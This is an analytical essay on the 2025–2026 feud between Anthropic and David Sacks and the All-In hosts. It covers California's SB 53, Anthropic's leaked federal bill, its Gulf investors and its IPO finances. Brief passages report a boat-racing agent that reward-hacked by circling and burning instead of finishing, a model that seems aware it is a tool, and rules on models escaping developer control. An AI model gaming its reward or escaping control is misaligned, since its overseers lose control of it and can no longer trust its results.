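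The column's remark about doomers most likely goes back to the All-In episode of 31 May 2025, which came out three days after Axios published Amodei's forecast about jobs. The hosts attacked Amodei by name. The transcript mostly doesn't show who is speaking, so some of the claims below may come from a host other than Sacks. But the hosts hardly disagreed with one another, and Sacks wrote much the same on X.

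### The moratorium

Congress was then working on what Trump called his "Big Beautiful Bill", which was mainly a budget but also contained a clause that would have stopped states and cities from enforcing almost any law on AI for ten years. The clause's supporters wanted to spare companies from rules that differed from state to state. Congress had no federal rules ready to replace them, so in practice developers would have faced very few rules.

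Anthropic lobbied against the clause. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* summarises the case Amodei made publicly in June. He compared safety tests on AI models to wind-tunnel trials for aircraft, which expose defects before anyone flies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing their safety policies voluntarily, but no federal law required it, and Amodei wanted a national standard that would.

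Shortly before the podcast, the news site Semafor had reported that people around Trump were furious with Anthropic, partly because of the lobbying. They also resented that it had hired officials from the Biden administration and disliked the forecast about jobs. Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, doubted that the lobbying would change much, because the clause already faced obstacles in Congress and the courts. He thought it might still be clever in the long run, since researchers like to work for a company with principles and Trump will eventually leave office.

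That is a strange plan for a business, because Anthropic would have been accepting a hostile White House for three and a half years in exchange for slightly easier recruiting. The measures the government took against the company in 2026 show how much harm such hostility can do. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic's leaders thought the moratorium was a bad idea.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. Anthropic's lobbyists can't have persuaded all 99 senators, most of whom had their own reasons to protect their states' laws.

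### The accusations on All-In

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, answered the episode point by point within days. He isn't neutral, because he thinks AI may well kill everyone, which makes him a doomer in the hosts' sense, though he also considers Anthropic too timid about regulation. He is more convincing when he gives reasons than when he calls the hosts' claims "Obvious Nonsense", as he often does.

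The hosts first said that Anthropic's warnings coincided with key moments in its fundraising, which they called a smart but nefarious business strategy. On this view, investors will pay more for a share in a company if they believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had already closed its latest funding round when Amodei made his forecast, so the warning came too late to help. His reply is weaker than it looks, because by July Amodei was telling his staff that the company would seek money in the Gulf. A company that raises capital so often will have a funding round shortly before or after almost anything it says, so the coincidence the hosts noticed is very weak evidence of a strategy.

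They then described a network of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Some of its wealthy supporters pay for work on the risks of AI, and the hosts accused it of "astroturfing", which means passing off a paid campaign as a popular movement. When Barack Obama shared a New York Times article about AI and jobs and called for a public discussion of the technology's benefits and harms, Sacks told Republicans on X that this was part of an "influence operation" organised by effective altruist billionaires to bring about global AI governance.

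Mowshowitz's best reply is that the hosts had conflated two different worries. Existential risk is the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ends human control of the future. Unemployment is an ordinary economic problem, and most people who worry about it have never heard of effective altruism. The hosts used "doomer" for both, and even called it a doomer story when a company blamed AI for layoffs. Yet they accepted that existential risk was real, and they expected AI to destroy many jobs, though they thought start-ups would create others. They therefore disagreed with Amodei about how fast jobs would go and whether new ones would replace them, a dispute that does not require a conspiracy on either side.

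He is less persuasive when he turns the charge of astroturfing back on the AI industry. He says the industry massively outspends the people who worry about AI, and has more lobbyists in Washington and Brussels than oil and tobacco combined. That may be true, but he gives no figures.

The hosts were right about the officials. Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra, who had both worked on AI for Biden, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised him on it. Mowshowitz answered, citing Semafor's own report, that Anthropic also employed Republican-aligned policy staff such as Benjamin Merkel and Mary Croghan. He thought the company was simply hiring talented people who had just lost their jobs. That is plausible, since few people had experience of AI policy in government and most of them had gained it under Biden. Still, the Trump administration had just thrown out Biden's AI policy and was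 bound to notice where the people who designed it went to work.

The hosts' largest claim was about a plan for global control of computing power. They said that before Trump's election, America was heading for a system in which the government would let only two or three companies build advanced AI and would use them to spread left-wing values. Their example of such AI was Google's image generator, which had produced pictures of a black George Washington. Mowshowitz replied that Google had made that mistake on its own. He believes the story about the chosen companies started with the investor Marc Andreessen, who at best misunderstood something a Biden official had told him.

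Mowshowitz dismisses too much here. Buchanan was the architect of Biden's Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports and which Anthropic had asked the government to tighten, so someone who dislikes government control of computing power had a real policy to object to. But the hosts were wrong to leap from a limit on exports to an Orwellian plan for controlling Americans, for which they gave no evidence.

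They also accused Anthropic of wanting to pause AI development. This was plainly false in 2025, as Mowshowitz could show from the public record. Amodei was building the most capable models he could, and his essays about the need to stay ahead of China had annoyed many people who worry about AI. In 2026, however, he wrote in favour of pacing development at the frontier.

In June Sacks also claimed that doomers had expected China to slow down if America did, and that events had proved them wrong. America hadn't slowed down, so, as Mowshowitz pointed out, nobody had learned what China would have done.

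Much of the rest of the reply is assertion. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic doesn't care about a "woke" agenda, and he is confident that Amodei believes his own forecast, though Mowshowitz himself finds it too aggressive. He may know these people well enough to judge, but his readers have only his word. He also says the hosts knew that some of their claims were false, but this is a guess about what they were thinking, and it is no better supported than the hosts' guesses about what others think.

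Sacks's own earlier view of AI weakens his charge. In 2024 he called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can, "a potential successor species". By August 2025 he was writing that predictions of mass job loss were "as overhyped as AGI itself", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was entitled to change his mind, but if he could reach the frightening view without being paid or manipulated, other people could too.

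### A billion dollars

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks returned to the donors in November 2025, blaming public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. He relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology and culture who has spent years mapping organisations concerned with AI risk. She counts hundreds that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI, and traces much of their money to a few donors. They include Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who was convicted after his exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. By her count such donors have given more than $1 billion, by far the most of it from Moskovitz's foundation, Open Philanthropy.

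Open Philanthropy did not dispute the sum. Its spokesperson told Roytburg that most of its work rests on a belief in scientific progress, that AI has enormous potential but also poses "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders of both parties share this view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, called the movement "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest. He argued that the similar language used by organisations on her map doesn't mean anyone coordinates them.

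Weiss-Blatt's finding is useful because if ten organisations tell a senator the same thing and one foundation pays for eight of them, the senator has heard fewer than ten independent opinions. There is also a link to Anthropic, since Tallinn and Moskovitz were among its first investors and Bankman-Fried put about $500 million into it. But donors spent the billion dollars on studying the danger as well as warning of it. Roytburg notes that Open Philanthropy has paid for technical safety research at AI companies, which few members of the public read.

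Sacks also had to show that the money changed people's minds. He cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. Many things other than donations could explain that gap, including censorship, faster growth in living standards and different experiences with technology companies. Sacks weakened his argument two months later at Davos. According to Fortune (2026), he called pessimism about AI a "self-inflicted injury" and said that optimism was a lot lower "in Western countries". A campaign to influence the American debate would not explain pessimism in other countries.

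Adelstein made the best objection, which is that most people who dislike AI worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires on Weiss-Blatt's map pay mainly for warnings about extinction. If their propaganda worked, one would expect the public to fear extinction too.

### Jack Clark's essay

Sacks had made the more precise charge a month before, in response to a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark had given the speech at a conference in Berkeley and published it on 13 October 2025.

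In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds clothes on a chair, but Clark said that we find a real creature, and that some people are spending a great deal of money to convince us it is only clothes. He expected AI to go further than almost anyone thought. He was "deeply afraid", partly because Anthropic's newest model increasingly behaved as though it knew it was a tool, and partly because AI models had begun to write some of the code for their successors.

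Sacks replied the next day in a post on X, quoted in Pietsch's (2025) *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" because he thought the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

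Sacks had in mind a familiar way that regulation can favour large companies. Much of the cost of obeying a rule is fixed, since a company needs lawyers, tests and reports whether it has a thousand customers or a million. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer with revenue of $500 million, but about 0.015% for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $65 billion in August 2026. A large company can therefore gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs smaller rivals a larger share of their revenue. Politicians are more likely to pass such a rule if the public is frightened.

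This argument combines a claim about motive with a claim about effect, and either could be true without the other. The economist Bruce Yandle gave the standard example in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more when the shops were shut. The Baptists were sincere even though the bootleggers profited. Anthropic could be like both groups, sincerely believing in the regulation it supports and also profiting from it.

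The evidence about motive mostly favours Anthropic. In his speech, Clark recalls a blog post that he and Amodei published in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. They had trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets and setting itself on fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Amodei said he loved the boat because "it explains the safety problem". This was four years before Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented the worry to protect the company, though he might find it more convenient to talk about now.

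The speech would also be an odd way to harm start-ups. In it, Clark asked the public to force companies like his to share economic data, to monitor their products' effects on mental health and children, and to publish what they know about misaligned models. He also predicted a crisis and urged people to have good policies ready for it, observing that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". That line is the most useful one for Sacks because, out of context, a suspicious reader could take it as a plan.

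*Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* was written by a journalist who had been in the audience and found Clark's unease genuine. The journalist added that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't make an enemy of the federal government. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that dismissing talk of safety as a mere commercial tactic is convenient for those who want AI to develop as fast as possible. It lets them skip the question of whether the danger is real.

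### Amodei's answer and the "DMV for AI"

Amodei (2025) answered on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril" and strongly agreed with recent comments by Vice President JD Vance. He also defended the company's record on start-ups, saying, according to a summary by AllMind AI, that Anthropic worked with them extensively and that the regulation it supported exempted them. The company had also given up revenue by refusing to serve businesses under Chinese control.

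The point about customers is a good one, since many start-ups buy Anthropic's models and a law that killed them would reduce its sales. But the start-ups that train competing models are different companies, so a developer could want fewer rivals while still wanting more customers.

The tone drew some mockery. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* listed what Amodei had felt the need to affirm, such as his commitment to American leadership, and described these points as obvious for the head of an American AI company. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, took Anthropic's side. Hoffman is a prominent donor to Democrats, so his support probably did not impress the White House.

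The argument resumed in August 2026, after Sacks had left his post. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, traces it to a claim the investor Gavin Baker made on All-In. Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei boasted Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's head of communications called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it himself. Baker's account is weak evidence of what Amodei said, because it is second-hand and its sources are anonymous.

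Amodei replied on regulation in a long post on X. He said that Silicon Valley libertarians think all regulation slows technology down and ends in regulatory capture, while people elsewhere think it restrains corporations. He said both views are too simple because everything depends on what the rules say. He wrote that Anthropic tried very hard to propose rules that slowed frontier developers down and gave smaller competitors an advantage. Many of these rules exempted companies whose revenue or spending on training was below a certain level.

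Sacks answered that any agency for AI would be "a DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) is the state office that issues driving licences, and it is known for slow bureaucracy. He argued that AI models would wait for approval while China's developers carried on. He also said that Amodei considered frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", whereas Sacks and his allies considered it "too powerful to centralize".

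Kahn replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety rules. San Francisco regulates its restaurants and has more than 3,000 of them. Large chains probably do find compliance easier, but the public is still better off with food inspections. The comparison has limits, because only a handful of companies can afford to train a frontier model, and losing even one to the cost of compliance would matter much more than losing one restaurant.

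Sacks's two objections are also in tension. If only frontier models have to queue, the delay falls on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and smaller developers can catch up, which is the opposite of regulatory capture. Regulation could both delay the leaders and protect them only if smaller developers had to queue too.

Sacks has a stronger case on open-weights models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall these models, so a rule that lets the government stop a dangerous model after release is nearly useless against them, and regulators may want to be stricter before release. In July 2026, 25 companies signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* quotes Amodei's denial that his company had ever advocated a ban. In August, Amodei said he wanted "rules of the road" that left room for such models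 while dealing with their particular risks. Anthropic would probably benefit if those rules delayed open models, even if Amodei proposed them for good reasons.

### Who bears the duties under SB 53

California enacted SB 53, the law most relevant to Sacks's October 2025 charge, two weeks before he made it. Anthropic was the only major AI developer to endorse the law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The law sorts frontier developers by whether they and their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

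| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Trains no model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None |
| Trains such a model, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
| Trains such a model, revenue above $500 million | All of these; also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and send the state regular summaries of risks from models used internally |

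A catastrophic risk here is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve, for example, a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control.

Small developers are therefore not fully exempt. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, stresses that every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, whatever its revenue. But few small companies are frontier developers. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second in training, so 10<sup>26</sup> operations take roughly 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is about $140 million for one model. A start-up that can spend that much can also afford to publish the model's release date, languages and intended uses online. A start-up that only adapts another company's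 model seems to be outside the law, because the definition covers only those who use, or intend to use, that much computing power themselves.

SB 53 therefore does little or no harm to start-ups, and Sacks's charge fails on the point he cared about most. He could answer that exemptions don't always last, since the legislature wrote that smaller companies' models may become dangerous too and that "additional legislation may be needed" then. But that would be a new law, which he could oppose when someone proposed it.

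Sacks was also wrong to hold Anthropic "principally responsible" for the states' activity. A California Legislature analysis lists SB 53's sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, had written a stricter one, SB 1047, the year before. Anthropic got him to soften SB 1047 but still didn't endorse it, and the governor vetoed it. New York's legislature passed its own bill in June 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). But Sacks's claim has sounded less absurd since October 2026, when Amodei boasted that Anthropic had "played a key role in SB53 (and other state laws)" and had wanted a stronger version.

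Anthropic does gain something from the law. When it endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Its extra costs are therefore small. Any companies that lose out are other large developers, which have to catch up if they publish less. Anthropic was open about this and called the result a level playing field. It argued that without the law, competition would tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. Preventing that benefits the public, and also Anthropic, which would otherwise be paying for safety work that its rivals could skip.

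A milder kind of capture fits the evidence better. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think-tank CSIS, compares state AI bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest failed while those that "mirror industrial practice" became law. Large developers are therefore required to do roughly what they were already doing. This suggests that the industry has more influence over the rules than the public does, though that is far from a plot against start-ups.

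### The leaked federal bill

Anthropic's later proposal for a federal law is a harder case for the company's defenders. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, argued that transparency was no longer enough and that the government should be able to block dangerous models. The rules would cover only developers that had trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations and had either earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

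The framework's computing threshold is a tenth of California's, equivalent to about $14 million by the calculation above, but its wealth test exempts more small companies. A start-up with little revenue that trains a frontier model must file a basic report in California. Under the framework, it would have no obligations until it met the wealth test. The alternative test of research spending is sensible because it covers a developer with billions from investors and no product to sell.

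On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, said it translated the framework's ideas into legislative language. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Both bills would make developers submit to outside evaluators. In Anthropic's version the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks whose securities they rated paid their fees.

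To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to go to a federal court and make its own detailed case that the model was dangerous. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it didn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

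The draft would also have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. But Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

Large developers would bear the duties in such a law and get nearly all the benefits. They would have one set of federal rules instead of several states' rules, evaluators with strong reasons to be lenient, and a government that needed a judge's permission to stop them. Small developers would gain and lose little. The draft therefore gives very little support to Sacks's charge that Anthropic wanted strict rules that only it could meet. It looks more like ordinary regulatory capture, in which a powerful industry helps write lenient rules for itself. OpenAI and Google would have gained as much as Anthropic.

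It also contradicted Anthropic's earlier statements. In the framework, Anthropic said Congress should not override state law unless it passed a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators. A year earlier, when it endorsed SB 53, the company had said regulators should be able to update rules as technology advanced.

*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes Cimino's defence in full. Cimino said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar mustn't be so high that nobody uses it. He also said that the draft left states free to protect children and whistleblowers, and he thought some members of Congress would not vote for any AI law without limits on regulation. Mowshowitz objected that courts can take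 their time weighing costs and benefits when the danger is a chemical spill, but not when a mistake might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to stop a model immediately and argue about it afterwards.

Cimino's concern about abuse probably explains the draft better than greed does. In June the government had used its export powers to restrict one of Anthropic's models, and by then the company was also in dispute with the Pentagon. A company with that experience would naturally want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department. Hashim also reads the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. But even if the fear was sincere, the draft would have made it harder to stop a dangerous model from any large developer.

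Anthropic retreated within days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would rewrite part of the draft. Cimino promised to clarify the language on overriding state law so that states would keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and ensuring that developers can shut a model down. He offered only further discussion of the rules for blocking a model. Amodei, replying to Calvin, agreed that the company could have handled the draft better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that some of Anthropic's other choices have done it real harm but still doubts that the original draft was better than no federal law.

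## The cost of training and the memo on Gulf investors

The hosts of All-In thought Anthropic warned of danger to raise money. The company did need money, and in July 2025 Amodei told his staff that it would seek some from investors in the Gulf. The message leaked, and critics took it as proof of hypocrisy. Whether they were right depends partly on why a company with such fast-growing sales was short of cash.

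### Paying before the customers do

A developer of frontier models pays for each larger training run before the new model brings in any revenue. It also has to have the chips for handling customers' requests running before the customers arrive.

Anthropic's own figures give a rough idea of the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) covers the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.286 billion, so computing took about 55 cents of every dollar of revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when the memo was written, and $16.96 billion a year later. If the company had needed to pay for the computing behind those later sales a year in advance, at the same rate, its bill in the summer of 2025 would have been $9.3 billion, nearly seven times its revenue for that quarter.

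If computing costs a share *c* of revenue, and revenue grows by a factor *G* between the day the company pays for the computing and the day it sells the output, the company spends *cG* dollars on computing for each dollar it receives. With *c* at 0.55, sales cover the bill only if *G* stays below about 1.8. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold, which made the shortage worse. If revenue had stayed flat, it would have more than covered the computing.

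The example overstates the problem, because Anthropic rents much of its computing power and can pay for it as it goes. The data centres' owners bear the early cost of building them. But the owners want long contracts, and they are unlikely to sign one with a customer that might run out of money. A large reserve of investors' capital therefore helps Anthropic get these contracts, even if it never spends the money.

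### The message to staff

Amodei posted his message on Slack, a workplace chat service, and Wired published parts of it on 21 July 2025. He said Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his estimate that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" available, which was more than the $61.5 billion at which investors had valued Anthropic in March. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without that money.

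He admitted that the plan would enrich "dictators", called this "a real downside" and said he was not thrilled about it. In a widely quoted sentence, he wrote that he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on".

The Economist's column prints "profit" where Wired has "benefit", a small error that is slightly unfair to Amodei. A rule against bad people profiting would only require a company to choose its shareholders carefully. No large business could follow a rule against their benefiting, because it would also cover bad customers and customers' bad customers. Amodei was rejecting this broader rule, which is easier to defend than rejecting the narrower one. However, his decision was about shareholders, so he would have broken the narrower rule too.

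Amodei also wrote in the message that Anthropic would accept only a narrow, purely financial investment. He thought the largest sums might come with requests for something more. He proposed to find out how much the company could raise without agreeing to such requests, which he guessed was still many billions, and to hold firm if the investors made them.

Amodei expected accusations of hypocrisy and answered them in advance. He argued that a person can consistently want a rule against something, then reluctantly do it once the rule has failed and everyone else is doing it. He is right in general. A person can campaign for higher taxes without voluntarily paying extra. But his competitors were also planning data centres in the Gulf, so the same reasoning would have let Anthropic reluctantly build one. Amodei needed some other reason for taking Gulf money but not building data centres there.

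### What he had said before

In March 2024 CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi investors for national security reasons. The bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares at the time, and Anthropic did not object to buyers from the UAE. A firm owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, bought about $500 million of them. Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic* describes another buyer, the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani, who paid $50 million and now values his shares at about $3 billion.

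Gulf investors therefore owned part of Anthropic more than a year before the memo, but their money had gone to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic. In July 2025, Anthropic itself began seeking Gulf capital to pay for its models.

Amodei's best-known warning about authoritarian states came between the two decisions, in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that democracies "need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI comes into the world, because otherwise authoritarian states might overpower them, or use AI against their own people. The essay is about who controls AI, and a passive shareholder has no control, so the essay need not conflict with the memo, although The Decoder presents them as conflicting.

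Anthropic's refusal of Saudi money in 2024 is harder to reconcile with the memo. The FTX shares were about as passive an investment as one could find, so it isn't obvious why Saudi ownership of them would be dangerous if Qatari ownership of new shares was safe. Unless differences between the three governments justify treating them differently, Anthropic was either too strict in 2024 or too lax in 2025. The published parts of the memo don't offer such a justification, and its argument from the size of the region's capital applies to Saudi Arabia too.

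### Shares and data centres

Amodei was willing to take Gulf investors' money but not to put data centres in the Gulf, because the chips would then be on the host country's soil. An investor who turns hostile can sell his shares, but a host government can cut the power, demand a share of the capacity or, at worst, seize the building. If Anthropic trained or ran its models there, the building would also contain copies of them.

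In the memo, Amodei recalled that Anthropic had pushed hard to keep big data centres out of the Middle East, because without a government ban AI companies would compete for ever closer ties with the region's rulers. The push failed, with OpenAI announcing a data centre in Abu Dhabi that May, and he said most competitors now saw nothing wrong with holding their largest training runs in the Gulf. He presented Gulf investment as a less objectionable way to make up part of the disadvantage.

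The distinction is sound, though limited. Whether Abu Dhabi gets a large AI data centre depends far more on Washington than on its returns from Anthropic. The usual objection is that money is fungible, so a Gulf government can spend those returns on its own chips. But it would still need an American licence to import them, and Abu Dhabi, whose state funds manage well over $1 trillion, already has the cash.

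### Who invested, and at what price

Anthropic took its first new money from the Gulf within six weeks of the leak, when the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, joined a $13 billion round in September 2025. The larger Gulf shareholder is MGX, an investment firm that Abu Dhabi launched in 2024 with Mubadala and the AI company G42 as founding partners. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX already owned some of Anthropic when it helped lead a $30 billion round in 2026. MGX joined the next round too, and Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reported that QIA did as well. The table leaves out the investment that Nvidia pledged in November 2025.

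| Date | Raised | Valuation | Gulf investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | None announced |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | QIA |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | MGX (co-leader), QIA |
| Mid-2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | MGX, QIA |
| November 2026 (stock-market listing) | $81.3 billion | $1.5 trillion | MGX |

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, the first formal step towards a listing. On 17 November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. Bloomberg reported orders for nearly seven times the shares on offer, and AP's *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gave a final price above that range and a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale beat the record that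 the rocket company SpaceX had set in June, when, as CBS News noted, it raised $75 billion. A Chinese news report, 界面's *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), adds that a simultaneous private placement of $26 billion took the total past $107 billion.

Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indices hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). By 28 November, Anthropic's market value had fallen from $1.76 trillion at the first close to nearer $1 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*), so people who bought in the offering had lost money within ten days.

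MGX told Bloomberg that its stake showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the first day's close, but did not give the size of the stake. If MGX had bought all its shares at the $380 billion valuation, each dollar would have grown to about $4.60, and a $20 billion gain would mean it had invested about $5.5 billion. At a $965 billion valuation, it would have invested about $24 billion. The actual investment probably lies between these figures, allowing for some dilution as Anthropic issued new shares and for what MGX bought in the offering. That would give MGX roughly 1.5% to 2.5% of the company. This is a large holding for one institution, and 界面 ranks MGX among the biggest shareholders, excluding the founders and strategic partners.

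It is also much less than Amodei's "$100B or more". Anthropic raised $108 billion in the three private rounds after the memo, and MGX can have supplied only a modest part of it. QIA's contribution would have to be enormous for the Gulf's share to be large. In hindsight, Amodei seems to have overestimated how much the company needed Gulf money. But he couldn't have known in July 2025 that investors elsewhere would be so eager, and a few early commitments of several billion dollars may have encouraged the others.

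### Losses that were not cash

IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026) shows that Anthropic lost $80.75 billion in the first six months of 2026, nearly twice its loss of $41.97 billion in the whole of 2025. Few companies have ever lost so much in half a year. A reader of the 2026 headlines might conclude that Anthropic spent all this money.

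Most of the loss was an accounting entry. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of it to changes in the fair value of financing instruments. Anthropic had raised some of its money through notes that convert into shares, and this part of the loss grew as the company's prospects looked better. Suppose a company sells a note for $1 billion, and the shares its holder will receive rise in value to $5 billion before the conversion. The company's accounts must then show that it owes $5 billion and has lost $4 billion, although it has paid out no cash.

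The operating result, which excludes such entries, was a loss of $693 million for the half-year, less than a hundredth of the headline figure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and calculates that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the period. By his count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion since its founding and still had $131 billion of it. "Profitable" is generous for a company with an operating loss, but he is right that Anthropic had spent little of its investors' money.

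Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended filing of 2 November. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. The company blamed $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations, and $5.0 billion of computing power rented under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than power reserved for years ahead.

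The dilemma is similar to the one in the worked example. A company that reserves too little computing power has to rent more at a high price when customers turn up, but one that reserves too much has to pay for idle chips if they don't.

Anthropic has chosen to reserve a great deal of computing capacity. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) found $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure in the October filing, and Mowshowitz put all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. In the November amendment, Anthropic gave a total of about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure". Google's cloud business accounts for $121.3 billion, up from $114.5 billion a week before.

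The money Anthropic had before the listing, plus everything it raised in November, would cover a little over a quarter of its computing commitments. The rest has to come from sales or more investors. Rijo says the commitments stretch over about two decades. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, about $68 billion a year, and computing continued to take 55% of it, Anthropic would spend nearly $750 billion on computing over twenty years. The commitments are therefore less extreme than they look, provided that sales never fall much below today's level.

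But some of the bills arrive much sooner. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes a deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for capacity from 2027 to 2031, and one with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can leave the SpaceX deal with 90 days' notice, so that commitment, at least, is less binding than its size suggests.

### What a financial investor can ask for

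Amodei's defence of the Gulf money depends on its staying purely financial. The defence is strong on voting, a shareholder's most obvious power. In the November amendment, Anthropic describes ordinary Class A shares, which carry one vote each, and Class N shares, which carry almost no voting power and are held mainly by strategic business partners. If MGX holds 2.5% of the company in Class A shares, it has a little over 1% of the votes, because the founders' special share has more votes than all the other shares combined. MGX also cannot choose the majority of the directors, whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects.

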